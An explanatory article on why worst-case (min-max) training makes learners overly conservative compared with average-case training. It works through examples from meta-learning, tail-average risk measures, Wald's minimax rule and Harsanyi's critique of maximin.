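# Why worst-case training can make learners overly conservative, and how the worst case is relaxed

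## Training for the average case and for the worst case

A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the search for values that keep its errors small. A model usually has to handle many different cases, so whoever trains it must decide how to combine the errors on those cases into one number. The usual choice is the average. Worst-case training instead uses the largest error, which pushes the model to do as well as it can on whatever case it handles worst. This protects cases whose large errors an average can hide, but it can also make ordinary performance much worse. People who work with such methods commonly call the result "overly conservative". Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the phrase in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where they warn that focusing exclusively on worst-case scenarios can have this effect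 in practice.

### Two objectives

The learner is a model with parameters $\theta$. A task is one of the cases used to train and evaluate the learner. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives telling cats from dogs in photographs and telling cats from horses as examples of two different tasks. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the learner does on task $i$, for instance by the squared difference between its predictions and the true values. The task distribution gives each task $i$ a probability $p_i$, which is how often the task occurs.

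Average-case training minimises the mean loss, weighted by frequency:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Worst-case training, or min-max training, minimises the largest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{i} \; \ell_i(\theta)$$

The probabilities $p_i$ appear in the average-case formula but not in the worst-case one. A task that comes up once in a million uses therefore counts as much in the maximum as one that comes up every day, as long as both are on the list. This is why worst-case training protects against failure on rare tasks, and also why people complain that it makes learners overly conservative.

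### The worst case as a game

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the worst-case approach to John von Neumann's game theory. The learner first fixes its parameters, and an adversary, called "nature" in the review, then picks whatever makes the loss largest. The learner's best choice is the parameters that make this largest loss as small as possible.

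The adversary chooses from an uncertainty set, which may contain individual cases or whole probability distributions over cases. (Kuhn and colleagues use "uncertainty set" for sets of cases and "ambiguity set" for sets of distributions, but many writers use one name for both.) How cautious the learner becomes depends on how much the set contains. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe the two extremes. If the set contains only the true distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and the problem is ordinary average-case training. The problem becomes plain worst-case training, which ignores any knowledge of how often each case occurs, when the set contains every distribution over the possible cases.

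It makes no difference whether the adversary picks one task or picks weights over all of them. Let it choose weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that are non-negative and sum to one, and let the learner face

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, and the adversary reaches that number by putting all the weight on the worst task. So the two maxima are equal for every $\theta$. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) use this equivalence to build a training method in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the weighted loss and shifts the weights slightly towards the tasks with high losses. Shifting the weights gradually avoids the abrupt switches between tasks that would come from training only on the worst task in each round.

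If the loss is convex in the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped) and some technical conditions hold, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. The weights the adversary chooses when moving first are the least favourable distribution, the mix of tasks that is hardest even for the best possible learner. Neural network losses are usually not convex, so for them the game describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

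What the adversary may choose differs from one research field to another, and the word "robust" covers all of the following.

- A change to an input. The adversary takes an existing photograph, say, and alters it so as to mislead the model. Researchers call the result an adversarial example.
- A subgroup or a task. Here the data fall into groups and the adversary picks the group with the highest average loss, an objective that *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) sets out in its plain form. Its uses now extend to language models: *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the choice of training text and the alignment of models with the preferences of different groups of people.
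- An environment. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, one task can be an entire maze or a simulated world with its own physics, and the adversary picks the maze.

A model trained to withstand altered pixels can still fail on a minority subgroup, because the adversary in its training could not choose subgroups. Tasks, subgroups and environments matter most for the complaint about conservatism in meta-learning. Unlike altered pixels, each of these usually has a frequency, which worst-case training ignores.

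### Meta-learning and MAML

Meta-learning trains a learner on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Hoppmann and Scholz imagine a collection with only ten pictures of each animal, too few to train a classifier from nothing. But telling cats from dogs and telling cats from horses call on much the same skills, such as finding the animal in the picture and recognising the shape of its nose or ears, and a learner can acquire those across tasks. The best-known method is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML looks for an initialisation, a shared starting value of $\theta$, from which one step of ordinary training is enough to fit a new task. For each training task it takes that step on a handful of examples,

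$$\theta_i' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the length of the step. It then measures the loss of the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples from the same task, and changes the starting point $\theta$ so as to reduce the total of these after-adaptation losses. "Loss on a task" in meta-learning therefore means the loss that remains once the learner has adapted.

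MAML adds up the losses across tasks, so it trains for the average case. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies meta-learning to modelling dynamic systems from data and argues that the standard approach overlooks how much tasks vary. Collins and colleagues kept MAML's adaptation step but replaced the average loss over tasks with the maximum, and named the result Task-Robust MAML (TR-MAML).

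### Mean, worst and tail average

Many measures lie between the mean and the maximum, and the most common comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted to limit the heavy losses of an investment portfolio. They started from value-at-risk (VaR), the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss, which is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least a chosen $\alpha$. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or the tail average, is the mean of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of losses. It is never lower than VaR, because it averages losses that are all at least that large.

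The table shows invented losses for three learners on ten equally common tasks. With $\alpha = 0.7$, VaR is the seventh-smallest loss and the tail average is the mean of the three largest.

| Learner | Losses on tasks 1 to 10 | Mean | VaR at 0.7 | Tail average at 0.7 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
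| C | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Average-case training might produce learner A, and worst-case training might produce learner B. If A's loss on task 10 rose from 12 to 120, its VaR would stay at 4 and its tail average would rise from 8 to 44. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) points out that VaR ignores the far tail, which can be an advantage when estimates of the tail are poor, but is dangerous when rare losses are real and huge. The paper also explains how to calculate the tail average when the tail doesn't contain a whole number of cases. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the worst quarter of ten tasks is two and a half tasks, so A's tail average counts the losses of 12 and 7 in full and the loss of 5 at half weight, which gives 8.6.

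The tail average can also be described as a game against a weaker adversary. Rahimian and Mehrotra show that it equals the largest weighted average loss an adversary can produce when no task's weight may exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its ordinary frequency. With ten equally common tasks and $\alpha = 0.7$, no task can receive more than a third of the weight, so the adversary spreads its weight evenly over the three worst. At $\alpha = 0$, every weight must equal the task's ordinary frequency, so the tail average is the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the cap stops binding and the tail average becomes the worst-case loss. Training can minimize the tail average directly, which makes it an obvious candidate for a compromise between the average and worst cases.

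All of these measures use raw loss. Regret, the loss minus the lowest loss achievable on the task, adjusts for tasks that are hard for every learner.

### Why anyone trains for the worst case

Good average performance is not enough when it can coexist with serious failures in a few cases. Collins and colleagues give the examples of fingerprint recognition in security systems and face recognition across demographic groups. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, mention a humanoid robot that quickly adapts its walk to plain roads but struggles on rough ones. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) gives an example from healthcare, where a model that fits most patients may serve a minority badly.

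Worst-case training can also help someone who cares only about the mean, because the mix of tasks in use may differ from the mix in training. Kuhn and colleagues regard exact knowledge of the distribution as unrealistic in many practical settings, and Collins and colleagues warn that a learner will overfit to popular tasks if the training data exaggerate how common they are. A learner's mean loss under any mix of tasks is at most its worst loss on a single task, so reducing the worst loss lowers the limit on the mean. Learner B's worst loss is 9, so its mean loss cannot exceed 9 under any mix of the ten tasks, whereas the limit for learner A is 12.

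In this example, that guarantee is worth having only if the shift is large. If task 10 grows more common while the other nine share the rest equally, A has the lower mean until task 10 makes up 46 per cent of use, compared with 10 per cent in training. Someone who expects task 10 to double in frequency should therefore keep A, and B is the better choice only if task 10 is expected to exceed 46 per cent. The guarantee also covers only mixes of the ten listed tasks, so a mix that contains an eleventh task, unlike the other ten, could push B's mean above 9.

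### Two tests for "overly conservative"

Wang and colleagues write that meta-learning methods such as TR-MAML, which train on the worst task, "might result in a highly conservative solution", since the worst case may have only a tiny chance of occurring. So far this is a suspicion about a mechanism, and the sentence sets no threshold for "highly". A learner that gives up some average performance for better worst-case performance is doing what it was trained to do, so calling it overly conservative requires a measure of conservatism.

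One test of worst-case training is how much mean performance the learner gives up for each unit of worst-case improvement. Going from A to B raises the mean loss by 2 and lowers the worst loss by 3, a ratio of about 0.67. Whether that is too much depends on what the losses stand for. It is a small sacrifice if a loss of 12 means an injury, but probably not worth making if it means a slightly blurred image. The ratio depends on how one measures protection. B improves the tail average by only 1, which makes the ratio 2, three times as high.

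In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) observe that critics call worst-case methods too conservative, and that defenders have trouble answering because researchers seldom measure the robustness they claim to provide. They measure it by how fast expected cost rises as the adversary gains a little freedom. By solving the same problem with uncertainty sets of different sizes, they trace a curve of expected cost against this sensitivity, which shows whether extra robustness would greatly increase expected cost for that problem.

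Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound how much performance a robust controller can lose through caution when it steers a simple kind of dynamic system. They compare it with an ideal controller that knows the true distribution of disturbances. The robust controller's excess cost grows at most in proportion to the radius of the uncertainty set when the set is small, and at most with the square of the radius for larger sets. The bound is useful, but it doesn't show how much the caution helps.

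A solution passes the other test if no alternative does at least as well in the worst case and better on average. This test doesn't require deciding how much worst-case loss to trade for average loss. Learner C passes, but B fails because C has the same worst loss, 9, and a lower mean loss, 5 instead of 6. C also matches or beats B on every task. The worst-case objective gives both learners a score of 9, so it doesn't steer training away from B. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives a stricter, task-by-task version of the test, called Pareto efficiency, in which a worst-case solution is efficient if no alternative is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.

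Such waste can occur in practice. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) studies two-stage decisions, in which some choices can wait until the uncertain facts are known. It reports that the large majority of solution techniques consider only the worst case and may return inefficient solutions. In its example of deciding where to build facilities, the efficient solutions did significantly better in scenarios other than the worst. With a neural network, finding a C proves that B was wasteful, but failing to find one proves very little, because nobody can search every setting of the parameters.

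## How rare, hard cases come to control worst-case training

The worst-case objective does not weight tasks by their probability, so a very rare task can determine what the learner does on all the others. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how large this effect can be.

### One odd task in a hundred

Suppose a learner has a single parameter, $w$, and outputs it on every task. There are 100 equally common tasks. The right answer is 0 on 99 of them and 1 on the remaining one. The learner's squared loss is $w^2$ on each of the 99 tasks and $(1-w)^2$ on the remaining one.

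Average-case training minimises

$$0.99\,w^2 + 0.01\,(1-w)^2 = (w-0.01)^2 + 0.0099,$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.01$. The mean loss there is 0.0099, and the worst loss, on the odd task, is 0.98.

Min-max training minimizes the larger of $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$. The odd task has the highest loss when $w$ is below 0.5, and the other 99 do when $w$ is above it. The maximum is therefore lowest at $w = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 on every task. Compared with average-case training, the worst loss is about a quarter as large and the mean loss is about 25 times as large.

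| $w$ | Loss on each of the 99 tasks | Loss on the odd task | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.094 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As $w$ rises, each unit taken off the worst loss adds more to the mean loss. The increase is about 0.05 per unit when $w$ goes from 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.8 when it goes from 0.4 to 0.5. Min-max training goes all the way to 0.5 because it minimizes the worst loss no matter how much the mean loss rises. Every $w$ between 0 and 1 is efficient, because moving it lowers one loss only by raising the other, so none of this increase is the kind of waste that learner B showed.

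If the odd task comes up once in a million uses instead of once in a hundred, average-case training gives $w = 0.000001$. Min-max training still gives $w = 0.5$, and its mean loss is now about 250,000 times the average-trained learner's. In both versions, min-max training raises mean loss by about a third as much as it lowers worst-case loss. That ratio is a poor guide to conservatism here because it doesn't show how rarely the protection would help.

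### The adversary's weighting

The game between learner and adversary gives another way to get 0.5. Let the adversary move first and put weight $q$ on the odd task, with the remaining $1-q$ on the other 99. The learner then faces

$$(1-q)\,w^2 + q\,(1-w)^2 = (w-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The learner's best reply is $w = q$, which leaves a loss of $q(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0 or 1, the learner knows exactly what to output and loses nothing. The loss is largest at $q = 1/2$, where it is again 0.25 and the best reply is again 0.5.

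So min-max training weights a one-in-a-hundred task as if it came up half the time, which is 50 times its real frequency. It weights the one-in-a-million task at 500,000 times its real frequency.

The weighting with $q = 1/2$ is the least favourable distribution for this problem. In general, it is the set of weights $q^*$ that solves

$$\max_{q}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

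According to MacTutor, an archive of the history of mathematics, the statistician Abraham Wald introduced least favourable distributions in the same paper as the principle of minimising the maximum risk. Lehmann later showed, in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (1952), that such a distribution exists under much weaker conditions than Wald had assumed, provided the number of possible decisions is finite.

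The term has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution* defines it as the weighting under which an already fixed decision performs worst. For a learner fixed at $w = 0.01$, this weighting is entirely on the odd task. But that makes a very easy problem to train on, because a learner that knew the weighting would output 1 and have zero loss.

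The answer is one half under at least two other losses as well as squared error. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, work out what the adversary maximises under various losses. Under squared loss, the learner's best reply is the mean of the target, and the leftover loss is the target's variance, which is $q(1-q)$ in the example. If the learner states probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, the leftover loss is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If it names one outcome and its loss is 1 when wrong, the leftover loss is one minus the probability of the likeliest outcome. With two possible outcomes, all three are largest at 50-50. The adversary picks the mix of tasks that leaves the learner most uncertain, however far that mix is from the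 real one. A milder form of this occurs in estimating a coin's bias, where the worst-case rule pulls every estimate towards one half.

Grünwald and Dawid also note that the adversary can never do better by moving first and may do worse. Suppose the learner must output either 0 or 1. If the adversary moves first, the learner replies with the more likely answer and loses at most 0.5 on average, but if the learner moves first, its worst loss is 1. The gap closes if the learner can choose by tossing a coin. A neural network can have such a gap too, so training it for the worst case may not be equivalent to training it with any fixed weighting of the data.

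### Which tasks move the parameters

Training changes the parameters step by step along the gradient of the objective. The gradient of the mean combines the gradients of all the tasks. For the maximum, a result from 1967 known as Danskin's theorem gives the answer, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states it in the form needed here. Write $F(\theta) = \max_i \ell_i(\theta)$ and let $I(\theta)$ be the set of tasks whose loss equals that maximum. If the losses are convex and have continuous gradients, then

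$$\partial F(\theta) = \operatorname{conv}\{\nabla \ell_i(\theta) : i \in I(\theta)\}.$$

The left-hand side is the set of subgradients, which take the place of the gradient where a function has a kink. The right-hand side is the set of all weighted averages of the worst tasks' gradients, with non-negative weights. If a single task has the highest loss, the set contains only that task's gradient. A task whose loss is just below the maximum contributes nothing, the same as a task with zero loss.

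At $w = 0.01$ in the example, only the odd task affects training. Its gradient is $-1.98$, so training raises $w$, although this makes the learner worse on the other 99 tasks. At $w = 0.5$, all the tasks have the same loss. The gradient is $+1$ for each of the 99 and $-1$ for the odd one, so the gradients cancel when the odd task gets half the weight, as it does in the least favourable distribution. In convex problems generally, the weights that make the gradients of the worst tasks cancel at the minimum form a least favourable distribution.

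A common shortcut is to find one worst case and take a gradient step to reduce its loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential paper on training image classifiers against altered inputs, justified this with a corollary to Danskin's theorem, under which the step lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss can rise however small the step is. If two cases tie for the worst and their gradients partly oppose each other, a step that follows only one gradient raises the other case's loss, and so raises the maximum, even where a step between the two would have lowered both losses. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The corrected method of Latorre and colleagues gained robustness faster early in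 training, but the usual method still did better on a common type of network, and they could not explain why.

### Why the losses come out equal

Suppose one task has a higher loss than all the others, and a small change to the parameters would still lower that loss. Because the other losses are below the maximum, the change would also lower the maximum, so the learner has not yet minimized it. Training can therefore stop only when another task's loss is equally high or when the worst task's loss cannot be reduced any further, for instance because its data are noisy.

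Grünwald and Dawid call a decision an "equaliser rule" if its expected loss is the same under every distribution the adversary may choose. The decision $w = 0.5$ is an equaliser rule. Losses can also become equal when engineers balance conflicting goals. In *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study a method that minimises the largest of several weighted losses, and note that under mild conditions its best solution makes all the weighted losses equal.

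The losses need to be equal only on the tasks that determine the solution, not on every task. Suppose 98 of the 99 ordinary tasks had a target of 0.3 instead of 0. Average-case training would then give $w = 0.304$. Min-max training would still give 0.5, because its solution depends only on the one task with target 0 and the one with target 1. The other 98 tasks would each have a loss of only 0.04.

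In the example, where all 100 tasks are equally common, min-max training gives the odd task as much weight as the other 99 together. Giving each task equal weight is average-case training, which leads to $w = 0.01$. Collins and colleagues describe the min-max solution as one that places equal importance on even the hardest and rarest tasks, which is misleading here. Min-max training makes the losses equal, mostly by making the easy tasks worse, as the loss on each of the 99 rises from 0.0001 to 0.25.

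Because the losses have to balance, the result depends heavily on the scale of each task's loss. If the odd task's errors were measured in units that made every loss four times as large, min-max training would move to $w = 0.67$. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) says that the plain worst-case objective makes sense when all the distributions are known to pose problems of comparable difficulty. Where they don't, the paper suggests adding a calibration term for each distribution so that no single one dominates the maximum.

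### Trouble with a strict maximum in training

So far the learner has reached its minimum without difficulty, but in practice the maximum is hard to train on. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) lists three reasons: the objective is not smooth, training on the worst task may not improve the others, and estimates for rarely sampled tasks become unreliable.

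The example shows this lack of smoothness. If training starts at $w = 0$ and takes gradient steps with step size 0.1 on whichever task is worst, $w$ goes to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and then 0.590, overshooting the best value of 0.5. The 99 tasks are now the worst, so the next step takes $w$ back to 0.472. It ends up jumping between about 0.444 and 0.556, where the worst loss is 0.31 instead of 0.25. Average-case training with the same step size moves $w$ smoothly to 0.01.

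Shorter steps fix this but take longer. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues give the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value as on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the maximum, against $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth objective. Ten times the precision therefore costs about a hundred times as many steps instead of ten times as many, although these are bounds and real problems can be kinder. Their remedy is to replace the maximum by a smooth function, which for unweighted losses is

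$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i(\theta)/\mu}.$$

The smaller $\mu$ is, the closer this comes to the true maximum. As *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a hard maximum depends only on the worst objective, while the soft version includes them all, weighted by how close they are to the worst. This changes the solution as well as the speed. With $\mu = 0.1$, the example gives $w \approx 0.31$, because each of the 99 tasks adds a term to the sum, so the number of tasks starts to affect the result again.

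Language models show the same instability. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on several reasoning tasks at once: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). Under strict worst-task training, the weight on the current worst task quickly rose towards one and stayed there until another task became worse. The other tasks got almost no weight for long periods, and Countdown got almost none after the early steps. This method changes the weights gradually, as TR-MAML does, so gradual reweighting alone is not enough to keep the weight from collapsing onto one task. In a test with nine tasks, putting more emphasis on the worst task raised the worst-task accuracy but lowered the average.

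Neglect is especially wasteful when tasks share skills. Corrado and colleagues compare training on the worst task alone to improving one coordinate at a time, with no guarantee of progress on the others. (Their own method keeps the task weights from straying too far from equal.)

Worst-case training has a further problem when the data set is so large that training must use small random batches. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, explain that such batches work for the mean loss because the gradient of a randomly drawn example equals, on average, the gradient of the mean loss. This is not true of the maximum loss. If each batch contains ten of the example's 100 tasks, nine batches in ten miss the odd task, and the worst task in those batches has target 0. A learner that follows the worst task in every batch therefore moves toward $w = 0.1$, far from the min-max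 answer.

Even when every task is present, the learner has only an estimate of each loss, and the largest estimate tends to belong to a task whose loss was overestimated by chance. Suppose 100 tasks all have a true loss of 1, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 1.25 on average, and training will focus on a task that is no harder than the others. A rarely sampled task has noisier estimates, so it can appear worst, or be overlooked, by chance.

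Mistakes in the data do more damage than noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler warn that one outlier can make the min-max solution meaningless. If someone typed the odd task's target as 100 instead of 1, average-case training would give $w = 1$ and min-max training would give $w = 50$. The two researchers suggest either letting the learner discard a limited number of examples or training on a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no outliers. Both repairs require fewer outliers than genuine rare examples. In their subsampling example, about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier keep the chance of failure to at most 3 per cent. No such repair can help when the rare task is a single entry on the list, because nothing in its loss distinguishes a real exception from a typing error. *Contextures* (2025) attributes the tendency of reweighting and worst-group methods to overfit to their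 sensitivity to outliers and their training dynamics. According to the paper, these methods usually need early stopping or much stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) than average-case training does.

### When the two objectives agree

The tasks in the example conflict because the learner must output a single number, which cannot be both 0 and 1. If each input revealed which task it came from, and the learner could give a different output for each task, it could output 0 on the 99 tasks and 1 on the odd one, for zero loss everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler state the general condition that if some setting of the parameters has zero loss on every example, the mean and maximum loss have the same minimisers. Training for the worst case then sacrifices no average performance. The kind of conservatism in the example arises only when tasks compete, either because the learner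 cannot tell them apart or because it lacks the capacity to fit them all.

A setting that is best on every task minimises both objectives, even if the lowest achievable losses are above zero. But min-max training may return a wasteful solution instead, as it did with learner B.

In meta-learning, the learner tells tasks apart by adapting to them. Suppose the example's learner takes one MAML step of length $\eta$ towards the target $t$ of the task at hand before anyone measures its loss. The loss after adaptation is

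$$(1-2\eta)^2\,(w-t)^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the step lands exactly on the target, so the starting point no longer matters. With $\eta = 0.25$, every loss shrinks to a quarter, but min-max training still gives $w = 0.5$ and its mean loss is still 25 times that of average-case training. In this example, partial adaptation narrows the gap between the two mean losses but leaves their ratio unchanged, and only complete adaptation removes the conflict.

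Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they face little conflict between fitting the hard cases and fitting the rest. Worst-case training may then add little to average-case training, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) when done on a finite data set. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes this argument about a broad family of reweighting methods.

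Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, however, found that worst-case training can help in such a case, because training rarely reaches the exact minimum. If rare examples make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, a learner can get its average error down to $\varepsilon$ while failing on most of them. They tested this on face detection, with about 274,000 image crops. They first removed every crop that an ordinarily trained network got wrong, so that they knew a perfect fit was possible. Their method drew half its training examples with equal probability and half according to weights that grew with the loss. It reached a test error of 0.14 per cent after 27 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training was still at 0.35 per cent after 14,000 passes. By then, only about one training example in 769 was still informative for ordinary training. Focusing on the hardest cases can thus lead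 faster to a solution that works for all cases, as long as the data contain no conflicts or errors, which the filtering had removed in this experiment.

### If use differs from training

Defenders of worst-case training can accept the arithmetic and still object to the complaint that the objective ignores how often each task occurs. If the mix of tasks in use may differ from the mix in training, as Collins and colleagues warn, the figure of one in a hundred deserves little trust, and nothing of value is lost by leaving it out of the objective.

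In the example, suppose the odd task makes up a share $s$ of actual use. The min-max learner's loss is 0.25 whatever $s$ is, and the average-trained learner's loss is $0.0001 + 0.98s$. The min-max learner has the lower loss once $s$ exceeds 25.5 per cent, so the reply holds for anyone who expects a shift that large.

The argument fails for smaller shifts. If the odd task makes up 10 per cent of use, ten times its share in training, the average-trained learner has a mean loss of 0.098, close to the 0.09 it would have if it knew the new mix exactly. The min-max learner still loses 0.25. In the one-in-a-million version, the odd task would have to become about 250,000 times as common before min-max training gave the lower average loss. Someone unsure of a frequency has reason to allow for a range of frequencies, but 0.5 is the right answer here only if that range includes one half.

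Min-max training leaves out how often tasks occur, but someone still has to judge this when deciding which tasks to put on the list. That decision has a larger effect than any estimate of how common the tasks are. Adding the odd task changes the min-max answer from $w = 0$ to $w = 0.5$, even if the task occurs once in a million uses.

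## The dispute over the maximin rule in decision theory

The worst-case rule comes from statistics, where the person choosing often has no frequencies to ignore. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers a statistician who must make a decision from data without knowing which probability distribution $F$ produced them. The statistician fixes a decision function $\delta$ in advance, which assigns a decision to every data set that might turn up. Its risk $r(F,\delta)$ is the average loss over data sets drawn from $F$. A minimax solution is a decision function that achieves

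$$\min_\delta\;\max_F\; r(F,\delta).$$

Decision theorists often count gains instead of losses and call the same rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The statistician averages the loss over chance variation in the data and takes the maximum only over the unknown $F$. TR-MAML similarly averages over the examples within a task and takes the maximum across tasks.

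Using results on zero-sum games, Wald proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. His case for using them was modest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his view, from a 1950 book, that a minimax solution is generally reasonable when there is no prior distribution or the experimenter doesn't know it. (A prior gives the probability of each possible $F$ before any data arrive.)

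### Estimating a proportion

Even where nobody has a prior, the rule can give odd results. The standard example is estimating a proportion $p$, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, from $X$ successes in $n$ trials. The obvious estimate is $X/n$. Under squared error its risk is $p(1-p)/n$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the data are noisiest. The minimax estimator is

$$\delta(X) = \frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}},$$

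which is the ordinary estimate after $\sqrt{n}$ imaginary extra trials, half of them successes. With $n = 100$ there are ten imaginary trials, so one success in 100 gives an estimate of 0.055 instead of 0.01.

The variance of this estimator is $np(1-p)/(n+\sqrt{n})^2$, and its squared bias is $n(\tfrac12-p)^2/(n+\sqrt{n})^2$. Because $p(1-p) + (\tfrac12-p)^2 = \tfrac14$ for every $p$, the two always add up to

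$$\frac{1}{4(\sqrt{n}+1)^2}.$$

For 100 trials that is 0.00207, whatever $p$ is.

| True $p$ | Risk of $X/n$ | Risk of minimax estimator | Minimax risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00207 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.00207 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00207 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.00207 | 21 |

With 100 trials, the minimax estimator has lower risk than $X/n$ only when $p$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the largest reduction in risk is 17 per cent. With 10,000 trials, the range narrows to 0.43 to 0.57 and the largest reduction falls to 2 per cent. If every value of $p$ is considered equally likely, the expected risk of $X/n$ with 100 trials is 0.00167, and the minimax estimator's risk is 24 per cent higher.

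Minimising average risk gives the same estimator if the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\sqrt{n}/2$, which is the least favourable distribution for the problem. For 100 trials, this prior is centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.15, and under it the probability that $p$ is below 0.01 is about one in 80 million. For 10,000 trials, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. A sensible belief about a coin would not narrow just because more trials were planned, since the plan provides no information about the coin.

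A different loss function removes the problem. Suppose the statistician divides the squared error by $p(1-p)$, so that an error of a given size counts for more when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The risk of $X/n$ is then $1/n$ for every $p$, and $X/n$ becomes the minimax estimator. So the example counts against applying the rule to raw squared error more than against the rule itself. But in choosing the loss, the statistician makes the judgement that the prior would otherwise have expressed.

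### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known attack on maximin came in an argument about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or talents. He argued that they would use maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that no rational person would use it.

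Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having the New York job. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

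He argues instead for maximising expected utility, which weights each outcome's value by its probability. Suppose the poor job is worth 0, the excellent job 1, and death minus 1,000,000. The rule then favours flying only if the chance of a crash is below about one in a million. Someone who dreads death more can assign it a more negative value, which lowers the threshold but never to zero.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement because it makes behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune, however small its probability. The min-max learner with one odd task among 100 has the same defect.

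Harsanyi's example depends on his assumption that the New Yorker has no chance of dying from any other cause. If a bus might also kill someone who stays, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. This does little to defend the rule, but it shows that the flight decided the choice because of which outcomes Harsanyi listed. He mentions a version of the rule that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on. Applied to the earlier learners B and C, which share a worst loss of 9, this version picks C because their losses first differ at the fifth-worst task, where B loses 6 and C loses 5. It would also favour the Chicago job if death were equally bad either way and the jobs were the only other difference.

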